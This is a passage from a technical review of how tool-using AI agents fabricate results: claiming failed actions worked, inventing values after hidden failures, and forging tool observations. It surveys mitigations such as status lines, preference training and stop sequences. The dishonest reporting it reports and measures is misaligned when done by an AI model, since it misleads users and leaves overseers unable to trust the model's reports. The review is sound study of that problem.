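The form of the failure mattered even more. Under the deployment-style prompt, explicit errors never led to dishonest answers, while redacted values with an "ok" status led to them most often. Corrupted values led to dishonest answers in 23.3% of cases, outdated or unavailable values in 18.6%, and responses that broke off before the value in only 3.5%. Dishonest answers are apparently more likely when the tool returns something that looks like a value than when the value is obviously missing.

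The overall rate of 14.1% therefore depends on the mix of failures. Six of the eight failure types in this benchmark return an "ok" status, and a service that reports its errors properly would cause far fewer inventions. Sethi and colleagues suggest that software check tool output and turn hidden failures into explicit errors before the model reads them. For the Oslo lookup, that could be a line of code that rejects an empty temperature field.

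They also tested a short addition to the prompt that requires the model to write a status line, either "OK" or "FAILED", before its answer and lists the conditions that count as failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 cases, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording.

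The status line was less effective with other prompts. With CrewAI's prompt, it cut the fabrication rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on a held-out half of the topics. When a response left out the line, the model fabricated almost half the time, so a harness could at least reject any answer without it.

Every tool call in this benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The results don't show whether the added instruction makes a model reject good data, such as a genuine reading of 0°C.

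*Failure-Transparent Agents* shows that an explicit error isn't always enough. The benchmark gives a model a request and the record of a tool that has visibly failed, then asks for a response. Human annotators judged 3,600 responses from six models under three sets of instructions. The figures are percentages of responses:

| Outcome | No special instruction | Instruction to be transparent | Four required fields |
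|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a failed action worked | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Details without evidence | 28.3 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Useful response | 74.9 | 89.2 | 98.8 |

The four fields are status, evidence, limitation and next action. Like the status line, they give the model a place to report the failure. Usefulness rose along with honesty, so the models didn't become honest by refusing to help. But this benchmark also contains only failures, so it can't measure false alarms.

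Differences in the requests explain why the rate without special instructions is high even though models were found to be honest about explicit errors. For the three models tested first, false claims of success were close to zero when the user asked neutrally, mentioned urgency or expected a particular answer, but reached 85% when the user forced a choice between fixed options. The average over all five kinds of request implies a rate of roughly 55% when the prompt pressed the model to conceal the failure.

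More capable models weren't always more honest under this pressure. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34% of cases, compared with only 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling Claude to be transparent cut its rate to 3%. A plausible explanation is that Claude is better at following instructions, including instructions to give an answer it has no evidence for.

Vuddanti and colleagues reported an 82.4% rate of false success for an untrained Llama of the same version and size. Their agents had to make calls and handle errors over several turns, while *Failure-Transparent Agents* tests a single response to a fixed failure, and the two studies used different graders. The 76-point gap between these tests of the same model is far larger than most training effects in this literature, so comparing a trained model from one benchmark with an untrained model from another would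 be a mistake.

### What training could still add

Training on thousands more examples of server errors would probably add little honesty, because the evidence on prompts shows that capable models already report an explicit error honestly when the user asks a neutral question. The examples could still teach models to recover from errors, and Su and colleagues found that training worked much better than a prompt for recovery.

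Hidden failures, which come with no error code, are a better training target. An agent has to notice for itself that a redacted string isn't an account balance or that last month's reading isn't today's temperature. Developers could also include requests that press for an answer, since explicit errors didn't stop models from inventing outputs in response to those. If reinforcement learning rewards lucky guesses, developers would have to fix the grading, as OpenAI did for its impossible tasks, because adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't change the reward.

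Training could also make honest reporting the default when nobody has written a suitable prompt, as in all nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined. They suggest using the status line as a training target. The line would be easy to grade, because a developer who injects the failures already knows whether each one should read "OK" or "FAILED".

The training data would need working calls that closely resemble the failed ones. One weather record for Oslo could have an empty temperature field, and another a real reading of 0°C. A database query that returns no rows might mean that the lookup failed or that the customer has no open orders. A model trained only on the failures may learn to report a tool failure whenever a result looks unusual, and would then misreport results that its tools did return.

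## The case for preference training against tool hallucination

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only what it should write. If a model tends to make up a parameter that the user left out, the training data can show it a better response but doesn't mark the made-up parameter as something to avoid. Preference training pairs the better response with the bad one, so it can lower the probability of that particular bad response. Xu and colleagues used preference training to reduce tool hallucination, by which they mean bad tool calls.

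### How a preference pair changes the model

DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a context $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The log ratio $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response $y$ has become since then. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log ratios into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as this difference grows. Any earlier tool output belongs to the context $x$, so DPO doesn't train the model to write it.

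The log ratios come from a reinforcement learning problem in which training maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the model's drift from the reference. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the context. Bradley-Terry, a standard model of preferences, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels and training needs no separate reward model.

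Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather without naming a city, which get_weather requires. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model has only three possible responses, and the pair prefers asking for the city over calling the tool with an invented one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first update pushes the raw scores as follows. The last two columns scale that update so that both methods raise the question to 25%:

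| Response | Before | Push from imitation | Push from DPO | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which city | 10% | +0.90 | +0.05 | 25% | 25% |
| Call the tool with an invented city | 60% | −0.60 | −0.05 | 46% | 37.5% |
| Announce an invented forecast | 30% | −0.30 | 0 | 29% | 37.5% |

At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After the DPO update, the log ratios are 0.916 and −0.470, and the loss is 0.626.

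DPO lowers the probability of the bad call more than imitation does, and its advantage grows as the bad call becomes rarer. Imitation pushes down each alternative in proportion to its probability, so a bad call with a probability of 2% would get a push of only −0.02. DPO would still start by pushing that call down as hard as it pushes the question up.

However, DPO raises the probability of the invented forecast from 30% to 37.5%. The preference pair doesn't include that response, so some of the probability removed from the bad call shifts to it. A developer who wants fewer invented forecasts needs pairs in which they are the rejected response.

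At the start of training, DPO differs from imitation because of how developers choose the rejected response. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, prove that if developers draw rejected responses at random from the starting model, the average first update points in the same direction as imitation. In the example, the invented call would be the rejected response 60% of the time and the invented forecast 30%, which gives the imitation column multiplied by 0.05.

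### Four kinds of bad call and two alternatives

To choose rejected responses, Xu and colleagues look for four kinds of bad tool call: unsuitable tools, pointless repeats, format errors and made-up parameters. Simple rules catch the format errors. GPT-4o judges whether a tool is relevant and whether each parameter has a basis in the conversation. Human annotators agreed with the classification in 139 of 150 cases.

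Xu and colleagues argue that models make these calls partly because they haven't learned when not to call a tool. If the city is missing, every possible call to get_weather is bad. Their method, Relign, therefore trains models to use two "indecisive" actions. The model uses ChangeTools to give up on the current tools when they don't suit the task, and TalkToUser to ask for missing information. The evaluation prompt describes both actions to every model, so Relign's advantage comes from learning when to use them.

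The training ranks a correct call above an indecisive action, and an indecisive action above a hallucinated call. Ranking correct calls first matters because a model could otherwise avoid bad calls by always asking the user. Xu and colleagues rank whole runs in a similar way, with success first, failure next and a hallucinated result last. They had noticed that models with many bad calls tended to produce a false result rather than report failure.

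Relign starts with supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 tasks from ToolBench. The researchers left 4,000 unchanged, gave 3,000 the wrong tools and removed parameters from the other 3,000. The correct response is ChangeTools when the tools are wrong and TalkToUser when a parameter is missing.

For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model attempted the same tasks, with ten samples in each round. GPT-4o sorted the sampled actions into correct, indecisive and hallucinated classes, and the researchers paired actions from different classes. This produced about 14,000 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, 17,000 for ToolLLaMA (a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ToolBench) and 19,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

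### Results on RelyToolBench

To test Relign, Xu and colleagues built RelyToolBench, which has 958 tasks. Of these, 348 are solvable, 348 come with the wrong tools and 262 lack a parameter. The Llama and Qwen baselines had already trained on 5,000 ordinary ToolBench examples. The table gives percentages:

| Training | Llama, tool hallucination | ToolLLaMA, tool hallucination | Qwen, tool hallucination | Llama, reliable pass rate |
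|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.8 | 56.5 | 49.2 | 65.3 |
| SFT alone | 23.4 | 29.0 | 25.7 | 69.6 |
| DPO alone | 46.1 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 66.3 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 17.7 | 30.1 | 24.7 | 73.7 |
| SFT, then DPO (Relign) | 14.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 77.2 |

The reliable pass rate is the share of tasks the model passes, minus the share in which a hallucinated call affected the final answer. For Llama, Relign raised the ordinary pass rate from 82.6% to 87.7% and cut the share of affected tasks from 17.3% to 10.5%. More than half of the 11.9-point gain in the reliable pass rate therefore came from a drop in successes that relied on a hallucinated call.

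These are large improvements, but the test favours Relign in two ways. First, GPT-4o both labelled the preference pairs and graded the results, so a model could score better by learning what GPT-4o overlooks. Second, nearly two-thirds of the benchmark tasks are unsolvable ones made with the same kinds of edit as 6,000 of the fine-tuning examples, and giving up can count as a pass on them. But Relign also improved results on the solvable tasks, so it didn't simply teach the models to give up.

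Xu and colleagues also tested Relign on APIBench, a set of tool-calling tasks that they didn't train on. When Llama received the correct tool documentation, its hallucination rate on the three parts of the benchmark fell from 9.3% to 6.5%, from 10.4% to 7.7%, and from 7.8% to 3.2%. These drops are much smaller than the one on RelyToolBench, partly because the starting rates were lower.

### Why fine-tuning did most of the work

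Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of Relign's reduction in bad calls for each model. For Llama, it removed 27.4 points, and DPO then removed another 8.8. DPO without this fine-tuning removed only 4.7.

The most likely reason is that Relign's pairs come from the model's own samples. A model that hasn't been trained on runs ending with TalkToUser will rarely produce that action, even if the prompt mentions it, so there are few pairs in which asking the user is preferred to a bad tool call. Fine-tuning makes the action common enough for DPO to learn from. It also trains the model directly on the right response in 6,000 cases, which is more efficient than waiting for the model to sample it by chance.

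Xu and colleagues think the lack of such cases is also why extra ToolBench runs didn't reduce tool hallucination. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 runs did raise Llama's reliable pass rate. Model size affected hallucination more. Among Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on 5,000 examples, the larger ones hallucinated less.

DPO can also fail because a model hasn't yet learned the format of a tool call. Chen and Yuille found that skipping the initial fine-tuning cut accuracy to zero for two small models, because the software couldn't read any of their outputs. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a less severe failure in an 8-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Kakao, which made correct calls in 90.0% of cases after fine-tuning alone and in 31.4% after DPO alone.

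DPO is still worthwhile after fine-tuning. It cut the remaining rate of bad calls by about a third for Qwen and by nearly two-fifths for Llama and ToolLLaMA. This fits the worked example, in which imitation has less effect on a bad response as that response becomes rare.

### From bad calls to invented results

Relign's main limitation is that it grades tool calls, not what the model claims the tools returned. To check for affected answers, GPT-4o receives the results of the hallucinated calls and judges whether the final answer repeats or follows from them. This covers only part of the problem, because the check is less likely to count an answer the more of it the model invents. For example, if a bad call returns an empty record and the model then reports 7°C, the answer doesn't follow from the result, so the check would find no connection.

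One of the paper's examples shows how a bad tool call can lead to a false answer. A user asks to download a translated document but doesn't identify the project or the job. The baseline model makes up the IDs "project123" and "job123", the tool replies as if both exist, and the model tells the user that it has retrieved them. The model trained with Relign lists the available projects, finds that an access token is missing, and asks the user for help.

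The baseline model invented the parameters but not the result, because the tool returned that text. A real service would probably reject "project123". The model would then have to report the failure or invent an answer, so avoiding the bad call would also avoid a situation where it might invent one.

How much this training helps depends on what the bad calls would have returned. Under their deployment-style prompt, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after explicit errors, but found them in 8.1% of cases where the tool reported success and returned no data. Suppose training cuts bad calls from 51 to 15 in every 100, roughly as Relign did for Llama. If the 36 avoided calls would all have returned empty records, and the model behaved like the one Sethi and colleagues tested, the training would prevent about three dishonest answers. If the tool would have rejected those calls with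 an explicit error, the training would prevent almost none.

Bad calls can also return real data about the wrong thing. Suppose a user in Oslo asks about the weather, and the model invents "London" as the location and accurately reports what the tool returns. The answer is wrong, but the tool result isn't invented. Preventing that call is valuable, but it doesn't reduce invented results.

The new actions might help more directly, by giving the model practice at ending a run without an answer. Here TalkToUser resembles the "FAILED" status line that worked well for Sethi and colleagues. But Relign's fine-tuning examples teach the model to stop because a call would be unsuitable. They don't specifically teach it to report that a suitable call returned nothing useful, so the benefit may not carry over to hidden failures.

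### Pairs that reject invented answers

Preference training can target invented results by including them among the rejected responses. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) does this with a multiple-choice format. Each question needs a tool, and the options are to answer directly, call a tool, ask for more information or say that the question can't be answered with the available tools. A direct answer is always wrong because the model can't get the information without a tool.

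Their preference pairs set the correct option against a randomly chosen wrong one, so some pairs reject a direct answer. To train on these pairs, they used reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), another form of preference training. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary tool-calling data with two versions that also learned from When2Call, one through fine-tuning and one through RPO. The middle three rows cover 1,295 questions that the available tools can't answer:

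| Measure | Baseline | Fine-tuning | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a call when no tools were provided | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Unanswerable: chose a tool call | 537 | 282 | 106 |
| Unanswerable: chose a direct answer | 181 | 121 | 90 |
| Unanswerable: admitted it couldn't answer | 218 | 520 | 850 |
| Kept the correct call, of 1,295 | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |

RPO reduced invented answers by half and unsuitable calls by four-fifths, which is some of the best evidence that preference training can reduce both. It also made the model more cautious. The model responded that it could not answer 138 questions for which a correct call was available, compared with 7 for the baseline. On BFCL, a separate test of tool calling, the model's accuracy stayed at 62.5%, so the added caution may matter less outside this benchmark.

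RPO did better than fine-tuning here, whereas DPO alone did little in Relign. Ross and colleagues wrote both responses in each pair in advance, so one was always correct, even if the model would not have produced it. This supports the idea that Relign's DPO stage depended on fine-tuning to supply good samples. But the scores in the table come from comparing the probabilities of four prepared responses, which is close to what preference training optimises. When the models wrote their own responses and GPT-4 classified them, RPO still beat fine-tuning, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 66.1 against 57.1.

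*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses DPO pairs whose rejected response invents both a missing tool and its output, while *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) penalises tool calls when no tools are declared.

Jung and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of imitation and preference training, because they used the same good conversations for both. Their pairs of good and bad conversations cover requests that are complete, that lack information or that no available tool can meet. Further fine-tuning on the good conversations alone raised the model's accuracy at asking for missing information from 63.9% to 80.6%, but cut its accuracy at making tool calls from 84.3% to 45.7%. DPO on the full pairs reached 91.7% at asking for missing information and 85.7% at making tool calls.

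They suggest that the model learned from imitation to ask questions, but not when to ask them. Their preference pairs also include unnecessary questions as rejected responses, which would correct that habit. The results come from single runs on a Korean benchmark, but a 40-point gap in call accuracy is unlikely to be noise.

Chen and Yuille choose rejected responses that the model is especially likely to produce. At each step of an expert's run, their method samples four actions from the model, discards any that match the expert's, and uses the most probable one left as the rejected response. The loss covers only the action. On a set of customer-service tasks, the method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate to 41.4%, from 21.7% with plain fine-tuning.

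If the model's most likely mistake is to report a result without calling the tool, this method could use that false report as the rejected response. But it trains only on situations from the expert runs. If those runs rarely include tool failures, the model gets little training on the situations that most often lead to invented results. Chen and Yuille measure task success but not how often the model invents results.

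Some preference data could make the problem worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trains models to prefer runs with few or no tool calls over runs with many, to discourage unnecessary tool use. That makes sense for questions a model can answer from memory, but applying the same preference to questions about live weather could reward an invented forecast over a real lookup.

Reinforcement learning gives an example of this trade-off. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to make the four-way choice in When2Call. Tool hallucination fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but the rate of false direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, which a developer who tracked only bad calls would have missed.

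Their own method, TRUST, compares a good and a bad response, as the DPO loss does, and gives more reward for decisions when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct response than to a wrong one. It cut false direct answers to 5.1%, but its tool hallucination rate was 17.8%, higher than with plain GRPO. Neither method is DPO, but both results support the point of the three-response example, that training against one bad response can leave another more likely.

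### When the tools change

Relign's improvements may also depend on familiar tools. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) reproduced Relign in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* and tested it on about 1,000 examples, each with six versions of the available tools. With the original tools, Relign lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of choosing a wrong or unavailable tool from 22.8% to 14.6%. When an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the original, Relign raised the rate from 50.4% to 55.2%. Averaged over all six versions, the rate rose from 41.4% to 42.4%.

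To find out why, the researchers removed the tool list and sampled ten responses to each request. The models often named the same tool each time, and Relign strengthened this tendency. As a result, the model tends to call the familiar name even when the current list contains a different one. Training that repeatedly rewards a correct call under a fixed name could plausibly have this side effect.

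The average is a harsh summary because the five altered versions together count five times as much as the original. Relign would still help a company whose tools rarely change, though it might not help an agent that connects to unfamiliar tools every day.

During training, Chen and Yuille rename tools consistently in both the descriptions and the calls, and vary the format of the calls. Without these changes, their 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 75.3% on altered tasks, but only from 90.9% to 88.5% on the original tasks. Adding renamed tools to Relign's pairs could therefore make its gains less dependent on particular tool names.

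## Whether learning to predict tool output makes a model write it

Developers who mask tool output during training and developers who train on it disagree about how training on it affects a working agent. Verma expects a model that has learned to predict tool output to write that output itself when it should call the tool. Zhang and colleagues reply that the harness always supplies the real output, so the agent never writes the text it learned to predict. No published study appears to have compared how often models invent tool output after masked and unmasked training on the same data. The available evidence comes from how models generate text and from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

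### Failing to stop, then writing a result

After requesting the weather in Oslo, a model forges an observation only if it keeps writing and the new text takes the form of a tool result. The chance of a forged observation is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{forged}) = P(\text{continues}) \times P(\text{tool result} \mid \text{continues})$$

In the ten-token Oslo transcript, the model gave the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.90 after its request. If it gave 0.02 to the token that opens a tool result and 0.08 to all other tokens, such as those that begin an answer, it would keep writing after 10% of its requests. A fifth of those continuations would be tool results, so the model would invent a tool result after 2% of its requests.

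Training on the end-of-turn token raises that token's raw score by 0.10 and lowers the score of the result-opening token by 0.02. If many such updates raised the end-of-turn probability to 0.999 without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens, the model would invent a tool result after 0.02% of requests, down from 2%, even though it had learned nothing about tool results.

The masked and unmasked losses both include this end-of-turn token, because the model writes it. Unmasking adds targets only later in the transcript, after the turn has ended. It could still encourage forging indirectly, because a model that has practised weather reports may be more likely to produce one when it fails to end its turn. Suppose this raises the share of continuations that are tool results from 20% to 80%:

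| End-of-turn token | Requests the model continues past | Forged, tool output masked | Forged, tool output unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loss | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Left out by mistake | 10% | 2% | 8% |

In a run with 20 requests, the chance of at least one forged observation is 0.4% or 1.6% in the top row and 33% or 81% in the bottom row.

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate a real difference in how much each training choice can change the forging rate. If a fifth of continuations are already tool results, training on tool output instead of masking it can raise that rate at most fivefold, because a share can't exceed 100%. Training a model to stop can cut the rate a hundredfold or more. A developer worried about forged tool results should therefore check whether the model is trained to produce the end-of-turn token before checking the mask on tool output.

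Unmasking also dilutes the loss on the model's own tokens, which slightly affects whether the model stops. This probably matters little because the same end-of-turn token follows every request and is easy to learn, but it could matter more where tool output makes up 99% of the transcript.

The formula doesn't cover a model that opens a results block without making a request, as Song and colleagues saw in *R1-Searcher*. Ordinary transcripts contain no examples of this, because each tool result follows a request. Unmasked fine-tuning therefore doesn't directly train the model to skip the call, so Verma's warning is less convincing for skipped calls than for results forged after a call.

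A model that stops properly can still report unsupported results. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, the harness supplied every observation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash invented values its tools had not returned.

### Separate turns and a single stream

How much the mask matters depends on the format of the transcript. Most current chat models end their turn after a tool request, and the result arrives in a turn of its own. Search agents such as *Search-R1* instead put everything in a single stream, where a closing search tag ends the query and an opening results tag comes next. The two formats give the model different training targets immediately after a request:

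| Format | Target with tool output masked | Target with tool output unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate turns | End-of-turn token | End-of-turn token |
| Single stream | None | Opening results tag |

When the tool call and its result are in separate turns, generation stops at the end-of-turn token, before the result begins. Unmasked training makes a weather report more likely after that token, but a working harness never lets the model generate there. If a misconfigured harness ignored the token, the model would continue from the kind of context in which it had learned to predict tool output, and would very likely invent a result.

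In a single stream, the unmasked loss trains the model to open a results block after its query. If the model gives the opening tag a probability of 0.3, cross-entropy pushes the tag's raw score up with a gradient of size 0.7. The same tag follows every search in the data, so its probability should soon approach one. Verma's warning is right about this format if nothing stops generation after the query.

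Masking tool output from the loss removes the training pressure to write it, but doesn't teach the model to stop. The token after the closing search tag belongs to the tool, so the masked loss has no target there, and the agent depends entirely on the harness to stop it. The prompt also usually describes a results block, and after the first search the context contains a real one, both of which can lead the model to write its own. Without a stop sequence, even a model trained with masking might invent results after most of its searches.

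The off-by-one error in the loss mask would also be worse in this format, because it would put the opening results tag back into the loss. A developer who believed the tool output was masked would then be training the model to start writing tool output itself.

Stop sequences can fail too. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on faults in deployed agents, cites a bug report in which a model invented a tool response even though the developer had set "Observation:" as a stop sequence.

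A prompt's wording doesn't reliably show which format an agent uses. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains a search agent whose prompt describes queries and results inside tags, much like a single-stream agent's prompt. The tags are only shorthand, and the agent uses Qwen3's native tool interface, with structured calls and separate tool responses. Anyone comparing masks across papers would need to check the tokens the model receives.

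Zhang and colleagues use separate turns, and each terminal result in their fine-tuning data begins with the words "New Terminal Output:". The unmasked model improved most at predicting this opening. A researcher could easily test whether the model writes tool output itself by searching for those words in the text it wrote during its 1,424 attempts at TerminalBench tasks, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often they appear there.

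Their error counts are weak evidence against frequent forging. The agent has to write its commands in a fixed format, so stray terminal output in its turns would probably cause errors. After fine-tuning, the unmasked 8B model received more results containing errors per run than the masked model (26.8 compared with 23.7), but its runs were also longer. After GRPO, it received fewer than the masked model (10.9 compared with 12.4), even though its runs were still longer. These counts would miss any forged text that the harness silently discarded.

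### When nothing makes the model stop

Gurram's study tested 13 models in a harness that set no stop sequence, so it shows what can happen without a reliable stop. Fabrication rates reached 42.5%, measured with a cautious rule that missed about a third of the cases an AI judge flagged.

Using the judge's figures, we can split each model's rate into the two parts of the formula. The table covers six of the models, with 200 runs each:

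| Model | Runs with no tool call | Fabricated, of runs with no call | Fabricated, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 69% | 65.5% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 63% | 77% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 67% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 27% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% | 14.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini invented results at almost the same overall rate, but for opposite reasons. GPT-4o-mini often ended a run without a tool call, but it usually gave a refusal, a placeholder or some other answer that didn't state a result. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always made its call, but when it didn't, it almost always invented the result. Stopping more reliably would help both models, while training them to admit that they had no result would mainly help GPT-4.1-mini in the runs where it failed to stop.

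Across all 13 models, the fabrication rate had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of runs without a tool call. Some of that correlation follows from how Gurram counts fabrication, since a run qualifies only if the model received no tool output. The counting rule doesn't account for all of it, because the share of no-call runs with an invented result varies from 24% to 93% in the table.

In almost all of the proprietary models' runs without a call, the model wrote its request and its final answer together instead of stopping after the request. Gurram didn't keep the logs needed to check whether the open models did the same.

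A model that answers right after its tool request, without waiting for a result, makes an unsupported result claim but doesn't forge an observation. Gurram's rates don't separate this from cases where the model also invents an observation first. The distinction matters for the dispute over masking because training on tool output could replace one fault with the other. In ordinary transcripts, a result comes between the request and the answer. A model that had learned this order thoroughly might forge a result before answering, where a model trained with masking would go straight to the answer. Just as many users could still receive invented information.

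The study can't establish which mask is better, because the finished models it compares differ in much more than their training losses. But Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls far more often with native function calling, which shows how much the interface can matter even when the weights are unchanged. Besides native function calling, Gurram suggests adding a stop sequence after the request or rejecting a final answer that follows a request the harness hasn't run. Any of these changes would take much less work than retraining the model.

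Replacing the simulated tools with real ones would probably help less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, 13.8% of runs contained fabrications with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The small difference makes sense, because a model that answers before its tool runs can't be affected by the tool's output.

### Training on tool output alone

If predicting tool output teaches a model to write it, the effect should be strongest when the loss contains nothing else. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their 8B model as a control. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on TerminalBench-2.0 after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning:

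| Tokens in the fine-tuning loss | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7 |
| Model's only | 9.2 |
| Model's and tool's, equal weight | 7.9 |
| Model's and tool's, double weight on the tool's | 8.1 |
| Tool's only, then model's only | 8.3 |
| Tool's only | 0.0 |
| Model's only, then tool's only | 0.0 |

After training on tool output alone, the model succeeded in none of 356 attempts. At the original model's success rate, we would expect about ten successes. A model that had already trained on the expert's commands also lost its skill after this training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting observations can complement learning to act but can't replace it.

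The paper doesn't establish why the models failed, so this result is weaker support for Verma than it looks. The models may have written terminal output in place of commands, forgotten the required command format, or stopped ending their turns properly because the loss no longer included the end-of-turn token. Any of these failures would score zero. Reading a few dozen of the failed attempts would probably show which occurred.

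The other rows suggest that the damage comes from dropping the model's own tokens from the loss. When the loss included those tokens, the score was still 8.1 even with tool output weighted double. A model that trained on tool output first and on actions afterward scored 8.3, so the damage was also reversible.

A short period of training on tool output needn't harm an agent either. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a working agent on terminal output alone for up to 100 steps, and its success rate rose on two of three sets of tasks. The agent had already been through reinforcement learning, and the outputs came from its own commands, so it may have had less to forget. Ordinary ECHO training also trains on terminal output alone, on a smaller scale, whenever every attempt at a task fails, because only the prediction loss then gives a signal. That loss has a small weight and shrinks quickly as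 the model learns what terminal output looks like, so the risk of overwriting other skills is probably small.

### Models that write tool output on purpose

Experiments that try to replace a tool with the model itself show what it takes for a model to write tool output. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the search engine from a single-stream search agent. The prompt tells the model to write the search results itself, between the same tags that *Search-R1* uses for real ones. The model produces its reasoning, queries, results and answer in one uninterrupted output.

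Existing chat models can write useful search results without further training on real ones. When the prompt explicitly asked for invented results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the correct answer to 87.2% of the questions in Bamboogle at least once in 1,024 attempts. That is a generous measure, and it gives little indication of how often a model would invent results without being asked.

Fan and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 in the required format and 0.9 otherwise, while a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1. They masked the text between the results tags out of the loss, even though the model had written it. The usual derivation of the mask doesn't justify this, because it keeps every token the model samples in the loss. Masking still improved accuracy for both Llama models they tested. They suggest that it encouraged fuller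 reasoning by discouraging the models from copying the results.

The advantage didn't hold in another experiment, in which the researchers trained without reference answers. Instead of checking an answer against a reference, this method rewards the model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. The scores are average percentages of exact matches on six question sets:

| Model | Self-written results masked | Self-written results unmasked |
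|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.3 | 48.4 |

Unmasked training did better for three of the four models, by up to nine points, so we can't conclude that masking self-written results always improves accuracy.

The masked models kept writing search results, which matters more for the question of forging. The prompt included instructions to write them, and the format reward encouraged the models to follow those instructions. Fan and colleagues say the mask covers the tokens enclosed by the results tags, so the tags themselves may have remained in the loss. Even if the tags were masked too, a mask doesn't penalise the model for writing a results block.

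The results a model writes can also be plausible without being good. When Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the self-written results with real search results, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 30.2 to 47.9, but that of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.1 to 35.5. The researchers suspect that Llama struggled with the difference between its own results and external ones. If so, training a model to rely on invented results could make it worse at using real ones, which would be a serious problem for an agent that still has tools.

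*Tool-to-Self* comes closest to directly testing observation supervision. Its initial fine-tuning masks the tool output in the usual loss but adds a separate loss for predicting it. During reinforcement learning, the software gradually withholds the visual tools, so the model has to write the missing observations. The real tool still runs in the background, and the model gets a reward for matching its output.

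Removing the prediction loss lowered the fidelity of the self-written observations from 0.783 to 0.486. This supports the worked example's assumption that learning to predict tool output makes a model better at producing it. But fidelity measures how closely the text matches the tool's real output, and the software decided when the model had to write it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prediction loss would make a model forge observations more often when its tools were available.

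Better predictions could still make forged observations more harmful by making them more convincing. The forgeries won't become much more accurate if the model lacks the necessary information, as it does when it forges a weather report for Oslo. In a preliminary experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning, *Tool-to-Self* looked at questions the model had initially needed a tool to answer. When the image contained enough evidence at the resolution the model received, training with tools let it answer up to 19% of these questions without them, beyond what a model trained without tools could do. The figure stayed near 2% when the evidence was missing.

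### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same transcripts in both formats, with separate turns and as a single stream. For each format, researchers would train one model with tool output masked and another with it unmasked. They would repeat each of the four training runs a few times with different random seeds, and also test the starting model, since it might already invent tool output.

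They would then run every model with the normal stop in place and with it switched off. Switching it off would mean ignoring the end-of-turn token as well as any stop sequence. If the analysis above is right, the results should look roughly like this:

| Format | Stop | Forged observations, masked | Forged observations, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate turns | On | Almost none | Almost none |
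| Separate turns | Off | Some | After most requests |
| Single stream | On | Almost none | Almost none |
| Single stream | Off | After many requests | After nearly every request |

The top row matters most for current agents. If unmasked models forged noticeably more observations there than masked models did, Verma's warning would apply even to a well-built agent. If they forged no more, the main objection to training on tool output would be weak for agents that use separate turns.

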